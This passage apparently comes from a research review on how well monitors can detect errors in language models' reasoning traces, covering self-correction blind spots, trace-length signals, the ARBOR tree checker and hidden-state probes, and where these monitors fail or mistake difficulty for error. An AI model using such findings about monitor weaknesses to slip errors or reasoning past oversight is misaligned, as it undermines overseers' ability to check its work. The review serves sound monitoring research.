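Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of errors inserted into grade-school problems when the errors came from the user, but only 1.9% when they were in its own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 97% for Llama-3.1-8B and averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding only the word "Wait" after the error raised these models' average accuracy on the grade-school problems from 18.3% to 79.6%, so they were often able to fix errors they had left uncorrected.

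Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to training data, since ordinary fine-tuning examples rarely contain words such as "Wait" or "However", while reasoning traces often do. When he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Most of those traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned to correct itself more generally.

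Tsui also tested errors that a model had made itself. He took flawed solutions by Qwen2.5-7B from the two easier parts of ProcessBench and showed them to the same model in a user's message. The model reached the right answer only 12.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for inserted grade-school errors. Tsui therefore warns that the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in practice. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the only natural errors it includes are ones the model had already failed to correct.

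Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted to teach self-correction without reinforcement learning, so they added mistakes to worked solutions and followed each one with an admission of error and the correct step. They then fine-tuned three small models to write the admissions and corrections but not the mistakes. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, where software can check every step.

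The training raised accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication, and by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and had the trained models continue. Some of the errors were synthetic. Others were natural errors, typical of these models, made by versions trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognised 94% of the synthetic errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

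The synthetic errors looked like natural ones. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 synthetic errors for each of 100 natural ones, and found an exact match for at least 95% of the natural errors in every model. The two kinds of error differed in where they occurred. The generator might put a wrong carry into any addition, while a model makes that mistake in the additions that are difficult for it. A researcher can therefore copy the form of natural errors almost perfectly and still overestimate how often a model will detect them.

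Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models can recover from an error without visibly correcting it. They started the thinking of four open reasoning models with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and compared the result at the end of the thinking with the final answer. In one case the thinking ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The three DeepSeek models recovered this way in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K tests and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected itself in the text.

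Phan and colleagues hid the question to test whether the models had solved the problem again after the thinking ended, and some models still recovered. They also found the pattern on newly written problems, so the models could not have been recalling memorised answers.

This hidden recovery almost disappeared without inserted errors. It occurred in at most 1.9% of all GSM8K traces, but that figure understates how often models recover, because most traces contained no wrong result to recover from. Among natural traces whose thinking ended with a wrong result, 5% to 11% went on to a right answer, depending on the model. In ordinary use, a wrong result in the thinking is therefore usually a reliable warning about the final answer, although the inserted-error tests alone would make it look like a poor predictor.

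### What recovery means for a monitor

If a monitor detected every inserted error and predicted a wrong answer each time, its precision would equal the rate at which the model carries errors forward to its answer. With Gemma on GSM8K, only 3.9% of the monitor's predictions would be correct.

Such a monitor could still be useful if each alarm triggered a retry. When nemotron retried, it corrected 39% of its wrong answers and made 5% of its right ones wrong. The table applies these rates to 1,000 alarms on Gemma's traces. This is only an illustration, since Gemma's rates might be quite different.

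| Problems | Wrong answers among 1,000 flagged traces | Repaired by a retry | Right answers spoiled by a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39 | 15 | 51 |
| MMLU | 223 | 88 | 42 |
| BBH | 409 | 161 | 32 |

Acting on every alarm would make the answers worse on the easy problems but better on the other two sets, even if the true BBH rate is closer to the 24% that the human annotators found.

Jia and Mu are more pessimistic, arguing that the trace is uninformative on easy tasks and that on hard ones errors spread before a monitor can intervene. The second claim doesn't follow from their experiments, which included no monitor. If an error occurs a quarter of the way through a solution, a verifier that reads each step as it appears could stop the model immediately, before it writes most of the text. An alarm is also most likely to be right on hard problems.

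Such a monitor could perform better or worse on natural errors than these figures suggest. Models recover from their own errors less often than from inserted ones, so an alarm about an error that affects the result should be a stronger sign that the answer will be wrong. But a long trace contains many natural errors in approaches that the model later abandons, and *ReasoningFlow* found that most erroneous steps did not feed into any answer. Experiments that alter a step in a short, successful solution mostly miss these harmless errors, so unaltered traces, such as those in *ARBOR*, are better evidence of how often natural errors determine the outcome.

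A more selective monitor would raise an alarm only for errors that are likely to reach the answer. Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's activations around the altered step to predict whether the error would reach the answer, and the best simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.78. They also trained probes to distinguish ignored, corrected and carried-forward errors. These probes were initially 99.9% accurate, but accuracy fell to 75.0% after Jia and Mu improved the labels, because the original labels had largely reflected which kind of error they had inserted.

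## Observed traces: whether warning signs in the text predict a wrong answer

Researchers can study natural errors instead of artificial ones by collecting a model's ordinary traces, grading the final answers, and looking for features of the text that are more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. This includes the many errors that don't make the final answer wrong, but it shows only correlation. A feature may predict a wrong answer merely because it is common on hard problems, or it may appear only after the model has written its answer, which is too late to stop the trace.

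### Length and difficulty

The simplest warning sign is a long trace. *U-Space* (2026) found that on four benchmarks the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports an unusually high AUROC of 0.965 for length alone on one benchmark. Devic and colleagues, whose multiple-choice results Althoubi reproduced, found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models.

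A monitor can count a trace's tokens as they are generated and raise an alarm at a limit, though it can't know the final length in advance. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's traces on 500 MATH problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its most accurate group and 44.4% in its longest, so if an alarm went off at the length where the longest group begins, 56% of the traces it flagged would end in a wrong answer. Accuracy fell much less with length for QwQ-32B, which routinely writes long traces.

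Trace length can predict failure just by indicating which problems are hard. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The model fails 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and every trace on a hard problem is longer than every trace on an easy one. Even if length is unrelated to success within each group, its AUROC over the whole test is 0.77. Length would then help an operator decide which answers to double-check, but the question might provide the same information before the model writes anything. Length also wouldn't help the operator choose between two attempts at the same problem.

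In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models. They compared each trace only with others on the same question, to remove the effect of difficulty. For most models, shorter traces were still more likely to be right, especially on the harder mathematics questions. The share of steps that belonged to abandoned attempts was a better predictor, and a lower share went with right answers in all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Using this measure to choose among 64 attempts per problem raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 10%. However, another language model read each complete trace to identify the abandoned steps, so the result applies to choosing among finished attempts.

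Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) tested unfinished traces in *ReasonOps*. They sorted sentences from 44,662 traces into seven kinds by their first three words. For example, "wait, let me" marks backtracking. A classifier that used these kinds to separate right from wrong traces on the same problem had an AUROC of 0.70 with the whole trace and 0.66 with the first half. Some of this performance may come from recognising which model wrote the trace. The traces came from 12 models of different strength, and a classifier using similar features plus common phrases identified the right model 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. In live monitoring, the halfway point is also unknown until the trace ends.

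The wording of a trace was least informative on the hardest problems, where a warning would be most useful. Lee and colleagues compared how often a trace pushes ahead, for instance by drawing a conclusion, with how often it hesitates or tries something tentatively. On problems that more than two thirds of the models solved, this balance predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.76. On problems that fewer than a third solved, the AUROC was 0.48, which is no better than chance.

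Warning signs don't transfer well between tasks either. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for trace length and problem on two sets of tasks. Hedging words were more frequent in wrong traces on one set but showed no clear difference on the other. A more varied vocabulary was associated with wrong answers on the first set and right answers on the second.

### The order of the sentences

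*The Tell-Tale Trace* looks for signs of failure in how a trace is organised. It tested five models on deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false values for its variables makes it true. For example, "(A or B) and (not-A or B)" is satisfiable because setting B to true is enough, while "A and not-A" is unsatisfiable. These problems are useful because a solver can check every answer and researchers can adjust the difficulty. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose difficulty levels at which a model solved between 30% and 90% of the problems.

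Text-matching rules assigned each sentence one of six roles: planning, assigning values, checking clauses, backtracking, announcing the answer, or other. The researchers used the sequence of roles to compute the share of each role, how often the trace returned to a recent pattern, and the transition entropy, which is high when the next role is hard to predict.

The researchers first compared wrong traces by Llama3-8B with right traces by Qwen3-14B on the same formulas. The wrong traces were shorter and more repetitive, spent more of their sentences checking clauses, and moved to an answer sooner. They call this pattern "premature verification collapse". But the two models also write differently, and when they compared Llama3-8B's wrong traces with its own right ones, most of the pattern disappeared.

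| Feature of the trace | Llama3-8B wrong / Qwen3-14B right | Llama3-8B wrong / Llama3-8B right |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,294 / 7,936 | 3,449 / 3,208 |
| Sentences | 40 / 60 | 41 / 41 |
| Share of sentences checking clauses | 61% / 49% | 60% / 63% |
| Share of sentences backtracking | 4% / 2% | 4% / 2% |
| Transition entropy | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.61 |

In this second comparison, only backtracking was clearly more common in wrong traces for all three models. For Llama3-8B, the difference was less than one sentence per trace, too small to judge a single trace by. For OLMo2-13B, wrong traces had higher transition entropy than right ones, the opposite of the supposed collapse. Belkhiter and colleagues tagged the steps of mathematics traces and also found more varied step types in wrong traces, along with more loops between building an answer and checking it. The loop count may partly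 reflect length, since longer traces have room for more loops.

The early-warning test used the same features, recomputed as each trace grew. The researchers rescaled each feature separately for each model and difficulty level. They set each model's alarm threshold from its own correct traces under the plainest of three prompts. They used half the problems to set the scaling and thresholds, and the other half to test them. The rescaling removes some of the effect of difficulty, but to use it, an operator would have to know in advance how hard a problem is.

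| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

The first two rows give only recall. The researchers did not report how many correct traces crossed the same thresholds, and they acknowledge that they did not characterise the thresholds' trade-offs. A monitor that flagged 80% of all traces at random would do as well on this measure. For Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B, the AUROC rose above chance only near the end of the trace, and for Llama3-70B it was weaker still. Llama3-8B's wrong traces average about 40 sentences, so a lead of 23 sentences puts the typical flag in the first half, when the score barely separated wrong traces from right ones. Many correct traces were probably flagged just as early. The researchers also did not compare their score with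 trace length alone, which they list among the baselines a practical test would need.

On unsatisfiable formulas, the usual mistake was to look for an assignment that works and then wrongly announce one, instead of showing that every case leads to a contradiction. Features that left out the answer itself separated these failures from correct traces with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91 when computed from the whole trace, but did barely better than chance, at 0.51 to 0.57, when computed only from the sentences before the answer.

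The diagnosis may still help correct wrong answers. The researchers asked Llama3-70B to retry 52 formulas that it had falsely called "satisfiable". The model corrected 6 answers when asked in general terms to be careful, and 44 when the prompt described how to search for contradictions. The second prompt also said that the formula "may be UNSAT", and every formula in the test was unsatisfiable. The prompt wasn't tested on satisfiable formulas, so we don't know how many right answers it would make wrong.

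### Tracking the state of a puzzle

A step can look reasonable on its own and still be impossible given what came before. In the 24 Game, a player must combine four numbers to make 24, using each number once. One trace in *ARBOR* had the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10. The model worked out that 6 / (10 − 8) = 3, then that 8 × 3 = 24. Both equations are true, but the second uses the 8 again. A monitor has to keep track of which numbers are left to detect this error.

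*ARBOR* does so in three stages. A language model first labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, opening a hypothesis, checking a result or closing a branch. Ordinary software then adds the step to a tree in which each node holds the state of the solution at that point, such as the numbers still unused. Finally, exact rules use the tree to check whether a result follows from the current state, whether a correct solution is still reachable, and whether a proposed answer is correct.

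The researchers ran *ARBOR* on 11,718 traces that Qwen3-8B produced on the 24 Game, ZebraLogic (puzzles about who lives in which house) and PlanBench (planning tasks such as stacking blocks). Four language-technology researchers then judged samples of the flagged steps. They confirmed 78% of the steps that *ARBOR* had flagged as unsupported deductions, compared with 9% of those flagged by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when it flagged an equal share of the text.

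This gap is weak evidence about PRMs in general. The PRM was trained on mathematics, while these tasks were puzzles and planning. It had no access to the exact rules, and it had to flag the lowest-scoring 1–2% of steps in every trace, even a trace without errors. *ARBOR*'s advantage was much smaller where exact rules help less. It scored 64% at finding repetition, against 62% for a text-similarity measure, and 32% at finding lines of reasoning that the model gave up too soon, against 27% for a method based on words like "alternatively".

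To find out which failures precede wrong answers, the researchers compared the odds of a wrong answer, meaning the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one, in traces with and without each failure. Among traces of equal length on the same task, the odds were 2.90 times as high when a trace contained an infeasible derivation, such as using the 8 twice. If traces without such a step were wrong 20% of the time, traces with one would be wrong about 42% of the time. To control for difficulty, the researchers also compared traces within the 785 problems that Qwen3-8B sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

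| Failure | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Odds ratio within the same problem | Median share of the trace it takes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible derivation | 2.90 | 4.57 | 2.6% |
| Recording a false result for a check | 1.70 | 1.19* | 0.4% |
| Leaving a workable hypothesis | 1.07* | 0.83* | 20.8% |
| Dropping an achievable subgoal | 1.24 | 1.18* | 46.7% |
| Rejecting a workable hypothesis | 0.87 | 1.03* | 37.5% |
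| Rechecking with nothing changed | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.3% |

An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% interval includes 1, meaning no clear association. The last column covers the part of the trace that the failure spans, such as everything the model writes between leaving a hypothesis and returning to it.

Infeasible derivations are therefore associated with wrong answers even when difficulty is held constant. Abandoning or rejecting a workable hypothesis mostly wastes effort, because the model usually finds another way or returns to it. Needless rechecking is associated with right answers, probably because a model that already has a correct solution often keeps checking it. The largest ratio in the study, 10.12, is for committing to an answer that contradicts the task or the model's own results, but that is close to the definition of a wrong answer.

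Infeasible derivations make a poor alarm despite their odds ratio of 2.90. They occurred in 56% of the 24 Game traces, 60% of the ZebraLogic traces and 96% of the PlanBench traces. Since only 4% of PlanBench traces had none and about a quarter ended correctly, an alarm at every infeasible derivation would flag at least four fifths of the correct traces. Whether the answer depends on the infeasible step is a much better sign. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers did, compared with 1% of right ones. The figures were 79% and 13% on PlanBench, and 35% and 15% on ZebraLogic. But a monitor can establish this only when the model commits to an answer, so it can withhold a bad answer but can't save the computation used to reach it.

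An invalid step is also weaker evidence of a wrong answer when the model's answers don't closely follow its written reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces from other problems never wrote a valid trace, but they still answered 82% of familiar grade-school problems correctly.

*ARBOR* compared its measure with length. Together, trace length and task name separated wrong from right traces with an AUROC of 0.86. The task name alone gave 0.84, because Qwen3-8B solved 78% of the 24 Game problems but only 26% of the PlanBench ones. The table shows how the other measures did when *ARBOR* divided all counts by trace length. The five local signals are repeated phrases, text similarity, switching words, the PRM's scores and the model's confidence in its tokens.

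| Predictor | 24 Game | PlanBench | ZebraLogic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (and task, when combined) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Five local signals, adjusted for length | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| *ARBOR*'s failure rates, adjusted for length | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

*ARBOR* clearly beat trace length on the 24 Game and PlanBench, but the local signals, which take much less compute, matched it on PlanBench. Nothing reliably beat length on ZebraLogic, though that result is uncertain because only 82 traces ended in a wrong answer, while 783 ran out of tokens and were left out. All of these figures use complete traces, so they measure how well the failures explain an outcome that has already happened.

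The study's closest test of early warning is whether the tree shows that a failure is about to occur. A classifier compared the state just before each failure with the state before similar steps where the same failure could have happened but didn't. For infeasible derivations, its AUROC was 0.78 on the 24 Game, 0.76 on PlanBench and 0.64 on ZebraLogic, where using only the previous operation gave 0.61. The classifier predicts bad steps rather than wrong answers, and many traces recover from bad steps.

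The method would be hard to use outside puzzles. It needs tasks whose rules software can apply exactly. To test whether a solution is still reachable, it also needs the known solution, a planner or an exhaustive calculation, and an operator who has one of these can usually solve the problem without the language model. The rule for infeasible derivations is more practical because it needs only the task's rules and the current state.

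### Errors in a step and errors in a prefix

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes step-level errors from prefix-level errors, which a single running score tends to conflate. A step-level error means that the current step introduces something false or unsupported. A prefix-level error means that the reasoning so far still depends on a mistake. Suppose a trace puts the total of the integers from 1 to 20 at 200, subtracts 63, then adds the numbers again and gets 210. The first step introduces an error. The subtraction introduces no new one, but the prefix is still in error until the model corrects the total. A monitor that tracks only step-level errors would therefore raise no alarm during the subtraction. One that never withdrew an alarm would keep flagging the trace after the correction.

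Lu and colleagues collected more than 8,000 usable traces from three small models on general reasoning tasks and on questions that require combining several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every sentence for both kinds of error. The researchers told it whether each trace's final answer was right and required the last prefix label to agree. They discarded traces whose labels broke this rule or changed without a plausible reason. People checked 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of those labels.

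These labels reflect hindsight. When the answer was wrong, the labeller had to find a turning point, so it may have marked an early step as an error even though nobody would have rejected that step at the time. The labels also can't identify traces that reach the right answer through uncorrected errors, because the rule requires the last label to mark the reasoning as sound whenever the answer is right. ProcessBench showed that such traces are common on hard problems.

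The detector uses the model's hidden states, not its text, to estimate step-level error and then prefix-level error. The table gives its results at the last step. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, calculated from the failure rates in the dataset.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.727 | 78.0% | 73.5% |
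| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.811 | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.922 | 87.5% | 51.7% |

The DeepSeek result is strong, but the Llama result is only slightly better than guessing. Lu and colleagues report no comparison with length or difficulty, which matters because their questions come from two sources. If a model fails one kind of question more often, a detector can score well by recognising the kind of question, just as the task name alone gave 0.84 in *ARBOR*.

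These verdicts also come at the end of the trace. The step-level results for Llama's traces are the most relevant to early detection because they are broken down by position. The detector found only 31–34% of the erroneous steps in the first third of the trace, compared with more than 80% in the last third, although about three quarters of its flags were correct throughout. The threshold was fixed at 0.5, and a lower one might have caught more early errors but raised more false alarms. The AUROC was higher in the first third (about 0.89) than in the last (about 0.82), which suggests that the detector could distinguish early errors from correct steps but the threshold was too high to flag most of them.

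## Hidden-state studies: whether internal activity gives earlier warning

Lu and colleagues' detector reads a model's hidden states, but they mostly reported how well it works at the end of the trace. Other researchers have looked for a warning much earlier, in some cases within the first few words. To produce each token, a language model passes a list of a few thousand numbers through its layers, and each layer updates the list. These lists are the hidden states. They determine the probability of every possible next token, but only the token the model draws appears in the text, so hidden states could contain signs that the reasoning is going wrong that a reader can't see.

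A probe could detect that the problem is hard, that this attempt is failing, or where the attempt went wrong. Only the last two are evidence about the reasoning. Because probes need access to a model's internals, most of the studies use small open models.

### Training and testing a probe

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. If h is the hidden state at some point in a trace, the probe's estimate of the chance of a right answer is

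p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for traces that ended correctly and low for the rest. The language model itself doesn't change. Since it computes the hidden states anyway, a probe costs far less to run than rollouts or a critic.

The test problems must be different from the training problems. Researchers often sample several traces per problem, and if traces of one problem are in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by memorising which problems the model fails. Subhnil and colleagues tried splitting the traces at random, so that 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, but with the smaller of their two models, the measured difference between two kinds of failure was 8.5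 percentage points instead of 3.7. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that a similar leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

Even when the training and test sets share no problems, a probe can still learn what hard problems look like in general. To rule that out, researchers have to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

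### Before an intermediate answer

A reasoning trace often contains several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", with one intermediate answer per chunk, and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the hidden state at the end of each chunk. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.84.

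They also trained a probe on earlier points in each chunk, before the model had written that chunk's answer. It was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through, 69% at the halfway point and 74% just before the end, compared with a peak of 79%. Always guessing "right" would have been about 77% accurate, close to the peak, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right. This comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, because its training gave less weight to right answers, which lowers plain accuracy.

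The probe's predictions before a chunk's answer may also be less early than they seem. The model wrote about seven intermediate answers per problem, so by the middle of a typical chunk it had already written earlier answers. If the chunk only rechecks the previous answer, the probe may be judging an answer that is already in the text.

The rise in accuracy at the end of a chunk may also have a simple cause. Just before the model writes a word, its hidden state has to contain what it needs to write that word, so a late probe may be detecting the next word rather than an earlier decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested whether probes could read the final answer itself. The probes did no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before.

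Probes may also need retraining for each kind of problem. The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.83 on grade-school problems but 0.63 on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on logic puzzles reached only 0.67 on them.

### The first few tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) reports a much earlier signal. Qwen3-8B attempted 1,500 MATH problems once each, half of them easy and half hard. A linear probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84.

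Sampling equal numbers of easy and hard problems doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so simply predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would give an AUROC of 0.77. Within the two groups, where problems still vary in difficulty, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.77 and 0.72. David also capped traces at 512 tokens, and more than a third reached that limit. If unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probe may partly have been predicting which problems take a long time to solve.

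Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why a high AUROC can't settle the matter. Some of the pairs of traces behind an AUROC come from the same problem and others from different problems. So

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. A monitor that rates only the problem's difficulty gives both traces in a same-problem pair the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. With one trace per problem, as in David's experiment, λ is 0, and difficulty alone could produce any AUROC the probe gets.

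Bulut then closely reconstructed the experiment with public data: 128 MATH problems, each with 256 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe after four tokens, all problems together | 0.849 |
| The same probe, comparing attempts at the same problem | 0.496 |
| Success rate of the other attempts at the problem, without reading the trace | 0.981 |

The second row covers the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. On these problems, the probe stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. Even across all problems, its AUROC fell to about 0.55 by 32 tokens and stayed near that level. Bulut's explanation is that the earliest hidden states still reflect the question, but this fades as the model writes more.

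A probe trained specifically to separate attempts at the same problem still detected a small signal, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. The signal was concentrated in three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failing traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. An early probe might therefore catch an occasional lapse on a problem the model can usually solve, but this one didn't detect the ordinary failures on hard problems. These results cover one small model on mathematics, and larger models could differ.

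Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that models detect errors internally that their text doesn't reveal. With Qwen2.5-3B, a probe of the hidden state at the end of the first step had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a word-frequency classifier applied to the step's text. The comparison is uneven because the hidden state also depends on the question, while the classifier's input was only the first step. This study also used one trace per problem.

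Their other experiments suggest that the probe mostly measures how difficult a problem is. When it chose among 12 attempts at the same problem, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, it did slightly worse than a random choice. Yuan and colleagues did find that, on the same problem, wrong traces got higher error scores on average than right ones, but they used complete traces and only 13 to 24 problems per model.

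A probe's signal has also been hard to use for correcting errors. When Yuan and colleagues shifted the hidden states away from the direction their probe associated with errors, accuracy rose by at most 4 points. Jia and Mu tried to stop Gemma from carrying inserted errors forward by shifting its hidden states along a single direction, but this had no effect. Using eight directions at once changed the behaviour in about a quarter of those cases.

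### Forty-eight tokens into a logic problem

Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a small looped model that runs each token through the same layers four times. The model answered questions that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The test used only traces with no stated answer in the first 48 tokens, which avoids the problem of answers already in the text.

At that point, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier that read the question and the same 48 tokens. The gap may be due more to the classifier's limits than to information missing from the text. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.770 on the same text, although it dropped to 0.523 when the labels came from each trace's first stated answer instead of its last. All of these figures are uncertain because the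 test contained only 45 wrong answers.

Question difficulty explains much of the result. Question length and the number of rules needed to solve the question gave an AUROC of 0.686 alone. Kirin therefore ran a second test on 1,164 deeper questions, with a baseline that combined six facts about the question with the model's confidence in its tokens. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

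Comparing attempts at the same question gave better evidence. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong trace, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. In a set of 237 pairs, it did so 76% of the time when the wrong trace was the first to state its answer, but only 52% otherwise. The probe therefore seems to detect that the model is about to rush to an answer. The word-frequency classifier did just as well on the 73 pairs, at 75%, so the rush can be detected from the text too. On grade-school problems and on another version of the model, the probe's results were too close to chance to show an effect.

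### Three kinds of failure

A wrong answer may mean that the problem is beyond the model, that one step ruined the attempt, or that the attempt could have succeeded right up to the end. The first case calls for a stronger model, the second for a return to an earlier step, and the third for another try. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether they could distinguish these cases using the model's hidden states.

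The researchers had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each write 144,000 traces on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. For each wrong trace, they ran 8 or 16 rollouts from the start and from roughly every second step. They then sorted the traces using a success-rate threshold of 0.1, which also defines the unrecoverable step.

| Type of failure | Success rate of the rollouts | Share of wrong traces (4B / 8B) | Missed by the probe (4B / 8B) |
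|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Never above 0.1, even from the start | 56% / 53% | 71.7% / 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | Above 0.1 at first, but never again after some step | 39% / 38% | 71.4% / 81.5% |
| Near miss | Still above 0.1 at the last step checked | 5% / 9% | 49.0% / 46.6% |

The model might be able to solve some of the problems counted as capability gaps if it had more tokens. Each rollout could use at most 4,096, about a quarter of what the original traces were allowed.

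The last column refers to a probe trained on final answers. The probe misses a wrong trace if it gives the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. Its AUROC of 0.81 comes from the last step, when the reasoning is over, so it isn't an early warning. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. When they removed the effects of trace length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

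A figure from the middle of the traces is closer to a test of early warning. Within groups of similarly difficult problems, probes on the same layers had an AUROC of 0.72 for the 4B model and 0.71 for the 8B model. This analysis still doesn't compare attempts at the same problem.

The high miss rates are partly due to the 50% cutoff. At least 80% of all traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe would put a trace's chance of being correct below 50% only when there was strong evidence of an error.

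The cutoff doesn't explain why the probe missed so many more of the traces lost at one step than of the near misses. With the 8B model, a gap of 12.5 points remained after the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the success rate from the start. With the 4B model, the gap was 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set as the smallest effect worth counting. One plausible reason for the gap is that a trace that has settled on a wrong approach looks much like one that has settled on a right approach, while a near miss hasn't settled on either.

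A second probe, trained on the success rates of rollouts from the wrong traces, reversed the pattern and rated near misses as more likely to be right than traces lost at one step. The two probes differed in several ways besides their labels, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. But the result shows that a probe's confidence depends on how researchers trained it, even when the hidden states are the same.

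### Finding the step where a trace was lost

In the traces lost at one step, the unrecoverable step usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

They chose the fraction f to fit other traces. With f = 0.75, the rule would pick step 15 of a 21-step trace. They counted a prediction within two steps as a hit, which is generous because each step has at least 400 tokens.

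| What the probe learned from | Model | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position of the unrecoverable step | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Rollout success rates | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final answers, choosing the largest drop in the forecast | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Rollout success rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The probe in the first row did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs. Averaging the predictions of five such probes gave a 2.6-point lead under one training setting but no clear lead under another. The method in the third row uses much the same idea as *AutoPSV*.

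None of these results tests live monitoring, because the length rule requires the trace's final length and the probe in the first row reads the finished trace.

A probe's forecast of whether the final answer will be right barely changes at the step where the reasoning becomes unrecoverable. With the 8B model, the estimated chance of a right answer was only half a percentage point lower at that step than at other steps in similar positions.

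The probes might have done better with less noisy labels. Subhnil and colleagues ran two collections of rollouts, and 84 of the 815 traces that one collection classed as lost at one step were given a different type by the other. They think this noise matters more than a misalignment that made the probes read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. For about half the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one. All the results also come from one model family and from hard mathematics. Given these limits, a better probe might still find the step where a trace is lost.

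Rollouts did much better than the probes. A search using rollouts came within two steps of the unrecoverable step in 80.4% of cases, after checking an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. But the search used the same rollouts that had defined the step, so the 80.4% figure is probably too high.

### Cheap scores for single steps

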